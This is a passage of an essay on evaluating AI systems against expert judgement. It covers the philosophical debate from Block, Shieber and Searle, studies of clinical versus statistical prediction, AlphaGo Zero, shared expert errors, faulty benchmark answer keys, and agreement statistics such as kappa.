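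If Ben-Yami is right, a tester who suspects that a system is a lookup table needs a better test of its behaviour and doesn't need to look inside. Block had considered the objection that a machine whose programmers finished last year cannot discuss this morning's news. He replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. He also extended the machine to a robot with a stored response to every possible series of sights and sounds, which he thought possible because sense organs can distinguish only a limited number of patterns in a finite time. A critic who names something that people do and the typing machine does not must also show that the robot could not do it. That is difficult, because Block stipulated that the robot would behave like a person in every situation.

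### Shieber's statistical proof

The Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, described each camp's view of intelligence with an analogy. Block's side thinks intelligence is like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a schoolboy can have the symptoms without the germ. Turing's side thinks it is like fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of perfect conversation, because being fluent just means being able to speak that way.

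Shieber conceded Block's logical point. He then asked how much a pass would prove if we accepted a tiny risk of error and considered only machines that could exist in our universe. He took the idea from interactive proofs, a technique in computer science in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions. Suppose a friend claims to be able to tell two colas apart. You toss a coin to decide which one to pour, and your friend names it. If the claim is false, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, you are therefore entitled to believe the claim, although you have not deduced it.

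To apply this to conversation, Shieber said that a system has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, including those that nobody ever tries. The tester draws *k* conversations at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−*k*/16). For 100 conversations this limit is about 1 in 500, and for 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

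The next step is to rule out the lookup table. A machine that relies on memory must store replies for half of all possible conversations, so its storage grows exponentially with their length. Shieber generously estimated that the part of the universe that can affect us holds at most 10²⁰⁰ bits. A message of about 670 bits has roughly that many possible forms. At one bit per letter, this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, conversations of about 800 words would fill it.

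Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the calculation. A table the size of the universe would last about 37 seconds in conversation, or 27 if the answers had to travel from the store to the conversation at the speed of light. A table with a radius of one mile, at a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds. Shieber argues that infinitely divisible matter would not help, because under current physics a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold.

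This is a strong answer to Block's suggestion that the machine might really exist. The statistical part of the argument is less secure, because it assumes that the tester samples evenly from all possible conversations, and real judges keep returning to familiar subjects. Shieber replies that a judge who adapts each question to the previous answers can be harder to fool than one who asks at random.

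Even if the table is ruled out, there may be other physically feasible ways to produce a mere imitation of thought without storing every reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Shieber claimed to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence.

His comparison with interactive proofs also matters for tests with expert judges. Such a proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the questioner stuck to topics that the program handled well. The psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts by post were in this position, and so is anyone who watches a rehearsed demonstration. Even a questioner can be deceived if the system has outside help. Shieber wrote a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other,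 the same method Jones uses at chess.

### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle made a broader claim than Block. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he argued that no computer could understand anything merely by running a program, however sophisticated.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of Chinese writing. He looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes other characters back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands nothing of the exchange, not even that it consists of questions and answers. A computer following the same rules would do only what he does, so it would not understand Chinese either. Searle concluded that a program handles symbols by their form, and that form alone does not give them meaning.

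The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the whole system of man, rule book and slips of paper understands Chinese, and the man is just one component, like a computer's processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argued, and still not understand a word of Chinese.

Defenders of the systems reply say that a man who memorised the rules would contain two systems, one that speaks English and another that speaks Chinese. If someone asks him in English whether he understands Chinese, only the English-speaking system answers. Searle found it absurd that memorising rules could create a second mind, and the argument has made little progress since. The example is also hard to imagine, because the man would have to remember an immense number of rules and apply them at conversational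 speed.

Block, who used a similar example, warned that intuitions about such cases are too easy to manipulate to settle anything by themselves. He reported an objection from the philosopher William Lycan, who invited readers to imagine shrinking to the size of a molecule and standing inside someone's brain, where the molecules bouncing about would not look like thought either. Unlike Searle, Block held that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent. He thought it mattered whether their internal states cause one another in the way ours do.

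Block's argument implies that a program that stores answers is not intelligent, but one that works them out may be. Searle's rules out both, along with a program that goes through every step of a good doctor's reasoning. Even if Searle is right, his argument cannot help a tester choose between two programs. Nor does it show that they perform badly, since the people outside the room get good answers in Chinese.

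### Weak and strong equivalence

In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two degrees to which a computer model of human thought can match the person. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm (the step-by-step procedure) and the same functional architecture (the basic operations that make up the procedure).

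Suppose one system multiplies two-digit numbers by looking up the answer in a table of all 8,100 products, and another multiplies digit by digit and carries, as children learn to do at school. When both work correctly, they give the same answers, so they are weakly equivalent, but they are not strongly equivalent because they use different processes. A tester who timed them as well as checking their answers might tell them apart, because the second system would take longer on problems with more carrying, and any mistakes it made would tend to involve a forgotten carry. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence about process if the tester records more than the final answer.

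An agreement test provides evidence only of weak equivalence, and only for the kinds of case it includes. Showing strong equivalence between a language model and a physician would be far harder. Hardly anyone thinks this is necessary, and Block's Martians would also fail a test of strong equivalence.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, propose a standard between the two. They argue that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They compare systems on seven features of this activity, which each system may realise in its own way. They call a match on these features "strong equivalence" and rename Pylyshyn's standard "hard equivalence". On their account, Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments, achieves weak equivalence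 at most.

They rated nine kinds of AI system, from early prompting methods to coding agents and "AI scientists" (programs that propose and rank hypotheses). For each feature, they decided whether a system really carries it out, only appears to, or does neither.

| Feature | What the solver does | Rating of the nine kinds of system |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Makes many attempts and reworks those that fail | All carry it out, some only on hard tasks |
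| Extension over time | Returns to a problem and builds on earlier attempts | All only appear to |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Notices that a question is badly posed and holds off from answering | All only appear to |
| Feedback from the medium | Lets the material, such as data or a proof, change the plan | Seven carry it out |
| Framing | Decides which problems are worth solving | AI scientists appear to |
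| Accountability | Defends choices to others and changes them when an objection holds | Four appear to |
| Formation | Becomes a different kind of solver through the work | Three appear to |

No kind of system carries out more than two of the seven.

### Are the seven features a fair standard?

In some respects this standard is fairer to machines than Pylyshyn's. It does not require a brain, and Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms choosing a nest. They also propose tests that both people and machines can take. In one, the tester poses a problem with too little information for a single answer and checks whether the solver notices. In another, the tester disputes the solver's answer halfway through and checks whether the solver addresses the objection, gives in or just writes more.

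Some evidence suggests that measurements of this general kind detect real differences. Richardson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rmus and colleagues, who gave 30 cognitive tasks to people and AI agents and could tell the two apart by how they worked, even on tasks where both performed equally well. But that experiment used measures specific to each task, not the seven features. Richardson and colleagues have not yet run their own tests. The ratings in the table are their judgements about idealised types of system, based on published research.

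Some of these judgements apply a stricter standard to machines than to other solvers. A slime mould avoids places it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there. Richardson and colleagues call this a memory stored in the environment and count the mould as an instance of the cycle. But they say that an AI agent that reads its own notes from an earlier session only appears to extend its work over time, because the solver itself must carry the earlier work forward. A scientist who relies on a laboratory notebook would have trouble meeting that requirement. Their reason is that an agent that only consults its notes may not have learned anything, and they suggest removing the notes to find out, but the same requirement should then apply to the mould.

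Framing raises a similar problem. The systems score badly partly because a person gives them their objective, but the specialists on MYCIN's panel didn't choose their problem either. Nor did they have occasion to return to the case months later or to change as doctors because of it. An experienced physician who recognises a rash at a glance shows few of the seven features in that moment. The features describe long creative work, such as research, much better than the single judgements that most agreement tests collect. A fair comparison of single judgements would apply the features to how the doctor and the machine acquired their skill, or leave most of them out.

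Richardson and colleagues also assume, rather than show from results, that intelligence consists in the process. They accept that a solver with a worse answer could score higher on the features. That may suit a researcher studying how minds work, but a patient would want to know whether the solver with the fuller process makes fewer mistakes on unfamiliar cases. Nobody has yet tested this for these features.

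Block's argument also applies to Richardson and colleagues' tests. His lookup table could contain sensible responses to a badly posed question and to a challenge halfway through the work. Richardson and colleagues use "process" to mean the visible course of the work, so a tester who records it is still, strictly speaking, observing behaviour. The tests are worth running because they record much more of that behaviour than a final answer does.

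### What outputs can and cannot show

Block's logical claim that outputs do not entail the process that produced them survives all of these replies. Shieber grants it, and Dennett concedes it when he amends his definition to add a condition on the inside of the machine. Only Ben-Yami contests what the example shows, by looking for a fault in the machine's behaviour that Block had tried to exclude. But the claim is modest, because outputs can still be evidence of the process, just as doctors diagnose infections from coughs and fevers that do not entail them.

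Critics of expert-match tests need the stronger claim that outputs are poor evidence of the process that produced them, and whether that is true depends on the test. If a judge can ask anything for an hour, no machine could succeed by memory alone, so success is good evidence that the system works out its answers somehow, though not that it does so as a person would. Most tests in medicine and professional work are far more limited. A program could pass a test of agreement on 100 photographs of moles by using a table of 100 stored answers. If the photographs and their labels have been published, the program may have stored them, and a perfect score would then be no evidence of skill in dermatology. Testing it on new photographs would rule out memorization but would not show which features of a mole it was using.

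## The case that being right matters more

People who hold the third position want to judge AI systems by whether their answers are correct. They see experts as a fallible stand-in for the truth, and argue that testers should use agreement with experts only when nothing better exists. If a biopsy can show whether a mole was cancerous, for example, they would score the program against the biopsy result, regardless of what dermatologists thought of the photograph or how the program reached its answer.

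### Meehl's comparison of clinicians and formulas

The argument goes back to *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), a book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a forecast. In clinical prediction, a trained person studies the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, the forecast comes from a formula or table built from past cases with known outcomes.

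*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) introduces the subject with the example of parole. A board member can read a prisoner's file and judge the risk of release, or a clerk can enter facts such as age and past convictions into a formula. If the board releases the prisoner, later events show which forecast was closer.

Meehl found about 20 studies that made such a comparison, and they strongly favoured the formulas. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) describes one typical task, which was to predict how well graduate students would do from their test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. Researchers have since repeated the comparison in many fields. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl described a meta-analysis (a statistical summary) of 136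 studies, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinicians.

If these studies had used the clinicians as the reference panel, every disagreement would have counted against the formulas, even when the formulas were right.

### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

Meehl's formulas were fitted to outcomes, but a researcher can also fit one to an expert's judgements. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, showed how to do this and warned against over-interpreting the result.

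Hoffman asked judges to rate people from profiles of scores, then found the weighted sum of the scores that came closest to each judge's ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The weighted sum had a correlation of 0.95 with this judge's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When the judge rated the same profiles again several days later, the new ratings matched the first set less closely than the weighted sum had, with a correlation of 0.88.

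Hoffman insisted that even a perfect prediction of someone's judgements would not reveal the judge's mental process. Suppose the judgements always equal *X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are two positive scores. They also equal the square root of *X*² + *Y*² + 2*XY*, which takes far more work to calculate. We cannot tell from the judgements which calculation the judge carried out, if either.

Hoffman called his formulas "paramorphic" because they captured some properties of a thing and left others undescribed, as a chemical formula does. He borrowed the term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so they have the same chemical formula, but optical tests reveal different crystal structures. Calcite that forms from aragonite is called a paramorph of it.

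His own results support the warning. He asked the judges to divide 100 points among the pieces of information by how much each mattered to them. The formula predicted one judge's ratings almost perfectly, but that judge's weights differed noticeably from the formula's, while a second judge, whose ratings it predicted less well, gave weights close to the formula's. A psychologist explained that he rated people's sociability by looking for patterns across several scores. A formula based on his description predicted his ratings slightly less well than a plain weighted sum did, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. The psychologist may have misdescribed his method, or the plain sum may have approximated a subtler method.

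If the formula does not work as the clinician does, someone who thinks the process matters has a reason not to credit it with clinical reasoning. But it may also lack some of the clinician's faults because of that difference.

### Formulas that beat their own clinicians

Lewis Goldberg, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, tested that possibility in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, and 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient on a scale from least to most psychotic, using only these scores.

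Goldberg fitted a separate weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the psychologists' ratings and the ratings these formulas produced with the diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |
| Most accurate formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.43 |
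| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Formula fitted to that average | 0.33 |
| Typical formula fitted to a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they came from. To check that the formulas worked on new patients, Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. They still beat the psychologists in 72% of comparisons.

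The improvement was small, and neither the psychologists nor their formulas were very accurate. But the result is a problem for the expert-match criterion. If one psychologist's ratings are the standard, that psychologist gets a perfect score and the formula loses points wherever it differs, even though in most cases those differences made the formula more accurate.

### Why removing inconsistency helps

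Goldberg's explanation was that people are inconsistent. A psychologist who is tired, bored or distracted may rate the same profile differently on different days. These changes have nothing to do with the patient's illness, so they make the ratings less accurate. The formula keeps the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores and applies it the same way every time.

A weighted sum also has a cost. If the psychologist correctly noticed that two scores mean something special in combination, the formula ignores this. Goldberg compared the gain with the loss using an equation:

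formula's advantage = *G* × *R*ₑ × (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* × √(1 − *R*ₑ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₑ is how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnosis, and *R*ₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist. *G* is the correlation between those two sums. *C* measures whether the psychologist picked up anything useful that a weighted sum leaves out.

For the typical psychologist, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The first part of the equation comes to about 0.07 and the second to about 0.05, so the formula's advantage is just under 0.03. The psychologists saw some real patterns that the formulas missed, but lost more through inconsistency than they gained from those patterns.

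The averaged ratings fit this explanation. When 29 people rate the same patient, their individual fluctuations largely cancel out. The average was more accurate than the typical psychologist, and replacing it with a formula did not improve accuracy further.

Dawes (1972) suggested another explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*. He reported that even weighted sums with random weights beat human judges, as long as each piece of information counted in the right direction. Goldberg's formulas may therefore have succeeded because weighted sums suit this kind of prediction, rather than because they preserved the psychologists' expertise.

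Fitting a formula to experts' ratings, or averaging them, cannot remove a mistake that all the experts make. If every psychologist gives too much weight to the same score, formulas fitted to their ratings will too. Goldberg quoted an earlier warning about such "common misconceptions". These may partly explain why the 29 psychologists' averaged ratings scored 0.35, well below the 0.46 for a sum fitted to the diagnoses. The sum also had the advantage of being tested on the same cases used to fit it.

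### AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, a system that matched experts less performed better. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules and learned by playing millions of games against itself. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, that for some problems human knowledge may be "too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable".

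In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues examined what the program gained or lost by learning without human examples. They trained a second neural network of the same design to predict the moves in human games, then measured how often each network's first choice matched the professional's move in games between professionals. The network trained on human games matched 54.3% of the moves, and the self-taught network matched 49.0%.

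An agreement test would score the network trained on human games higher than the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero. Yet AlphaGo Zero was much stronger, and beat the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. It was also better at predicting which professional would win, with an average squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. After three days of training, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

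Part of the gap in matching moves may be harmless, because a position can have several good moves and a professional plays only one. Agreement also did not always fall as strength rose. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and matched 51.3% of the professionals' moves. The comparison shows only that ranking by agreement can be wrong, and we know it was wrong here because the rules of Go decide who wins.

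### The arithmetic of shared errors

How well agreement with experts indicates accuracy depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes. Suppose they answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 85% of the time. In every 100 cases, they all get the same 10 wrong, perhaps because they learned the same false rule. On the other 90, they make mistakes independently, and each is right in 85 cases (94.4%).

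Two of these experts agree on all 10 misleading cases because both are wrong. On each of the other 90, there is an 89.2% chance (0.944²) that both are right and a 0.3% chance (0.056²) that both are wrong. They therefore agree on about 80.6 of those 90 cases, and on about 90.6% of cases overall.

A perfect system agrees with an expert only when the expert is right, which is 85% of the time. An imitator that copies the experts' shared errors but none of their individual ones is wrong on the 10 misleading cases and right on the other 90, so its accuracy is 90%. It agrees with an expert on the 10 cases both get wrong and the 85 both get right, or 95% of the time.

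| System | Accuracy | Agreement with one expert | Agreement with the majority of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 85% | 90.6% | 95% |
| Imitator of shared errors | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Perfect system | 100% | 85% | 90% |

The perfect system comes last on both measures of agreement. It falls below the human ceiling of 90.6%, so a tester who used that ceiling as the pass mark would reject it. Using a panel does not solve the problem, because a majority vote removes the experts' individual mistakes but keeps the ones they share.

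In this example, a system loses a full point of agreement for each misleading case it gets right. It gains about 0.9 points on average for each other case it gets right instead of wrong. Scoring by agreement therefore rewards most improvements in accuracy but penalises those that go beyond what the experts know.

If the experts are still 85% accurate but their errors and the system's are all independent, agreement rises steadily with the system's accuracy. Two experts agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5% of cases. A system agrees with an expert on 78% of cases if it is 90% accurate, and on 85% if it is perfect, which is the highest score possible with independent errors.

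A tester who knows only how often the experts agree cannot tell which situation applies. Experts who are 95% accurate and make independent errors agree on 90.5% of cases, almost exactly as often as the 85% accurate experts who share errors. To tell the two groups apart, the tester needs some cases where the truth is known by other means.

### Proving that a system is better than its labels

Under certain conditions, testers can show that a system is more accurate than people even when people's answers are all they have to test it against. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes how to do this for systems that sort items into categories, by comparing an upper limit on the labellers' accuracy with a lower limit on the system's.

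How often labellers agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, because two labellers who both give the one correct answer must agree. If each is right 90% of the time, and one being right makes the other no less likely to be right, then both are right, and therefore agree, in at least 81% of cases. So if labellers agree in only 81% of cases, their average accuracy can be at most about 90%, the square root of 81%.

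The lower limit on the system's accuracy is how often it agrees with the combined human labels. This figure counts shared mistakes as correct and leaves out cases where the system is right and the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues assume that when the labels are wrong, the system is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If so, the cases left out at least make up for the shared mistakes, and the system's true accuracy is no lower than its agreement with the labels. If this lower limit is above the labellers' upper limit, the system is more accurate than the average labeller.

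Xu and colleagues applied the method to published results. In one test, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They estimated that the labellers' average accuracy was at most 87.9%, while a language model called SemBERT matched the combined labels 91.9% of the time. Given the method's assumptions, they were more than 99.9% confident that SemBERT was better than the average labeller. In a smaller test of whether a text is positive or negative, the best model also had a lead, but they were only 62% confident that it was better. When the same kind of test had five categories, the best model matched 59.1% of the labels. This was below the upper limit on the labellers' average accuracy, 66.0%, so the method could not show that the model was better.

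These confidence figures allow for the limited number of test items, but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false. The imitator in the example above breaks the second assumption. An expert makes 15 errors in 100 cases, and the imitator repeats 10 of them and corrects only 5. It would agree with the majority of a very large panel on every case, so the method would estimate its accuracy at 100% when it is really 90%. The perfect system would agree with the majority on 90% of cases. The upper limit on the experts' accuracy would be about 95% (the square root of 90.6%), so the method could not show that the perfect system was better than the experts.

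To check their assumptions, Xu and colleagues ran two tasks with known answers, in which ten people looked at pictures and named the most common colour or shape. Both assumptions held. But the models learned from computer-generated pictures, not from the people's answers, so they had no human mistakes to copy. A model that learns from human labels may well copy the mistakes in them. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers, where possible, to check the assumptions for each new task.

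### Physics problems with errors in the answer key

By 2026, AI systems were good enough at some expert tasks to expose mistakes in the reference standard. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from specialists in theoretical physics. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem is to take a published calculation about black holes in five-dimensional spacetime and find the equivalent result in four dimensions.

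OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, solved 49 of the 50. At first it seemed to have made several more errors, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases.

A simple agreement test would have counted those answers against Astra. Chandra and colleagues could correct the score because a physicist can redo a calculation and find the faulty step without relying on the specialist's authority. But rechecking only the answers that differ would miss any mistake that Astra and a specialist shared, because their matching answers would look correct and nobody would have a reason to check them. Some of the specialists had used AI tools on their problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

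Other collections also have faulty answer keys. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six sets of physics questions used to test AI. In the three sets drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 cases in which an OpenAI model had been marked wrong and found the model at fault in only four.

Many of these cases were marking faults rather than expert mistakes. In one, the reference answer for the tension in a rope was √6*P*/18 and the model gave *P*/(3√6), which is equal, but the automatic marker gave the model zero. A clearer case of faulty material is a set of 50 expert-written questions on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids. Reviewers corrected the reference answers or clarified the questions in 29 cases and dropped one question. With the same marking method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6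 Sol went from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Some of the other increases are less informative. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions written by experts, the same model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the reviewers removed questions they judged to be flawed, which cut the set from 202 questions to 116. The average number of correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91, but the percentage rose because the model had been getting most of the removed questions wrong. The reviewers had checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run. They may have been right to remove the ones they did, but a fair review would also look for flawed questions among those the model had passed.

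### Judgements with no later outcome

The main reply to the third position is that many expert judgements have no independent check. A physicist can redo a calculation to check it, but cannot check in the same way whether the problem was worth solving. Chandra and colleagues make this point about their own field. In their experience, AI systems lack physicists' "taste" in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They admit that they cannot measure this, and that physicists are far from agreeing on what is interesting.

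Even when the outcome of a decision is known, it may not measure the decision's quality, which is why the MYCIN team scored the system's advice against experts' judgement instead. Outcomes can also be missing for a whole group of cases. A parole board can learn whether the prisoners it released committed new crimes, but not whether those it kept in prison would have.

Some of the outcomes in the research on prediction were themselves expert judgements. The outcomes in the studies that Meehl reviewed included professors' ratings of their students, and Goldberg used diagnoses from the hospitals and clinics that treated the patients. In these studies, as in the Boston emergency study, being right meant agreeing with people who knew more about the case. Their judgement is still a better standard than the opinion of someone who has seen only the test scores or the triage notes, but using it means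 that the third position also depends on experts.

Supporters of the third position can answer that experts who share a false belief are still wrong when there is no known outcome to show it. They can also test experts on cases where the outcome is known and apply what they learn to the other cases. Goldberg intended his method for people such as a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, who only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. He tested it on patients with known diagnoses and assumed that the result would hold for cases where nobody knows the answer.

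That assumption is more plausible when the checked and unchecked cases are alike. If a hospital has biopsies for some moles, it can estimate how often its dermatologists make the same mistake about similar moles. A physicist's record of correct calculations is much weaker evidence of good judgement about which problems to study. For moral questions, it is unclear what would count as a checked case.

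## How much agreement is enough when experts disagree

Judging an AI system by whether it matches experts only works if the experts give a reasonably definite answer, and on many tasks they don't. The specialists who rated MYCIN's prescriptions agreed with one another only 59% of the time. Before scoring a program against such a panel, a tester has to decide how much agreement to expect and whose answer counts when the experts differ.

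### Measuring agreement

The simplest score in an agreement test is raw agreement:

*P*ₒ = matching answers / all cases

Agreement can be high just because most cases have the same answer. If an expert examines 100 patients and finds a disease in 10 of them, a program that labels every patient negative, without using any data about them, agrees with the expert on 90%.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

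κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance if both raters kept their overall proportions of each answer but gave the answers at random. With two possible answers, it is the product of the raters' shares of positives plus the product of their shares of negatives. For the program that always outputs "negative", *P*ₑ is (0.10 × 0) + (0.90 × 1) = 0.90. That equals its raw agreement, so its kappa is 0, whereas perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

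A program that finds 8 of the 10 positives and raises 5 false alarms labels 13 cases positive, so chance agreement is (0.10 × 0.13) + (0.90 × 0.87) = 0.796. Its raw agreement is only three points higher, at 93%, but its kappa is (0.93 − 0.796) / (1 − 0.796), or about 0.66.

Many experts grade on a scale, where a near miss matters less than a large error. Quadratic weighted kappa allows for this by squaring the difference between the two grades:

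κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference on the same case) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

An error of one grade counts as 1, an error of two grades as 4 and an error of three grades as 9.

Both kinds of kappa compare two raters who judge the same cases. Researchers use Krippendorff's alpha when there are more than two raters, or when different people rate different cases. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works for categories and graded scales.

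### Where the statistics mislead

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, but this correction makes it hard to compare kappas from different sets of cases. Yannakoudakis and Cummins (2015), in *Evaluating the performance of Automated Text Scoring systems*, advise against using kappa at all. In one of their examples, a marking program passes 80% of the essays that the examiners passed and fails 80% of those they failed. Its kappa is 0.60 if the examiners passed half of the essays but 0.49 if they passed 80% of them, although the program is right equally often.

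Yannakoudakis and Cummins give another example that they count against kappa. One program agrees with the examiners on 40% of essays and has a kappa of 0.12, while another agrees on 65% and has a kappa of 0. But the kappa of 0 is fair. The second program passes three-quarters of the essays that the examiners passed and three-quarters of those they failed, so its verdicts carry no information about theirs.

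They recommend a different coefficient, Gwet's AC, which assumes less chance agreement when one answer is very common. In the example of the 100 patients, though, AC hardly distinguishes the useful program from the useless one:

| | Always says "negative" | Finds 8 of 10 positives |
|---|---|---|
| Positives shared with the expert | 0 | 8 |
| Negatives shared with the expert | 90 | 85 |
| False alarms | 0 | 5 |
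| Missed positives | 10 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 93% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.66 |
| Gwet's AC | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Publishing the four counts along with any coefficient is safest, because readers can then easily see that one program missed every sick patient.

Quadratic weighted kappa tends to rise with the number of grades on the scale, especially from two to five. A fixed pass mark, such as the 0.70 that testers often require of essay-scoring programs, is therefore usually easier to reach on scales with more grades.

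### The human ceiling

A less arbitrary pass mark is the human ceiling, the level at which trained people agree with one another, which varies a lot between tasks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline abnormalities. In trials of the American psychiatric manual DSM-5, clinicians diagnosing major depression agreed with a kappa of 0.28. A program that scored 0.5 on depression would be doing well, but the same score on an easy task might be poor.

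A tester who scores a program against a majority vote of experts should score another expert against the same vote. In the earlier example of experts who are each right 85% of the time and make independent errors, two of them agree on 74.5% of cases. A majority vote of three is right about 94% of the time, so a program exactly as accurate as one expert would agree with the vote on about 81% of cases. It would seem to exceed the human ceiling by six points while being no better than a single expert.

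### Voting and discussion in eye disease

When experts disagree, the tester can take a vote, have them discuss the case until they agree, or keep all their judgements. The choice can change both the answer key and how well the tested systems appear to perform.

Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, and doctors grade the damage from photographs on a five-step scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 photographs separately, then discuss each disagreement until they reached a consensus.

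The final grade differed from the original majority vote on 113 photographs, or 6%, and in 97 of these it was more severe. Of the 210 photographs that the specialists finally graded as moderate or worse, the vote had missed 25, or 11.9%. Working alone, each specialist had caught only 74% to 82% of the 210. The weighted kappa between the vote and the final grades was 0.91, which barely reflects these missed cases.

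Some of the changes corrected plain mistakes, such as taking a speck of dust on the lens for a lesion. Others came from deciding where one grade ends and the next begins, which the official definitions had left unclear. The specialists said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice. So the discussion partly found the right answer and partly made a new rule, which another panel might have made differently.

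Krause and colleagues then scored three versions of a grading algorithm against both standards. The figures below show how well each version detected moderate or worse disease, measured by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the algorithm ranks a randomly chosen photograph showing that level of disease above a randomly chosen one that doesn't.

| Reference standard | Original algorithm | Original with sharper images | Final algorithm |
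|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Consensus after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

The ranking is the same under both standards, but the vote made the two weaker versions look better than they were. For mild or worse disease, the vote also hid most of the improvement from sharper images, which raised the score by less than 0.01 measured against the vote but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus.

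A likely explanation is that the earliest signs of the disease are microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that may fill only one pixel of a low-resolution image. People often overlook them too. When three general ophthalmologists voted on the same photographs, missed microaneurysms accounted for 36% of the differences between their vote and the specialists' consensus. An algorithm that detects microaneurysms the voters missed gets no credit for them if it is graded against that vote.

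These results favour discussion over voting, at least for photographs that experts can examine again together. But discussion is slow, and the consensus was still an opinion about a photograph. Krause and colleagues did not check it against other kinds of eye scan or against what later happened to the patients.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

Voting and discussion both end in a single answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object to reducing several people's ratings to one "gold" label, because a criterion may have more than one valid interpretation and a rater may consider several ratings correct.

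One alternative is to give a program credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose its answer. If seven of ten experts choose answer A and three choose B, the program scores 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and nothing for C, which no expert chose. This makes sense if the experts split because of reasonable differences of opinion. But if the three who chose B had mistaken dust for a lesion, the program would earn credit for repeating their mistake.

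### Why physicians disagree in HealthBench

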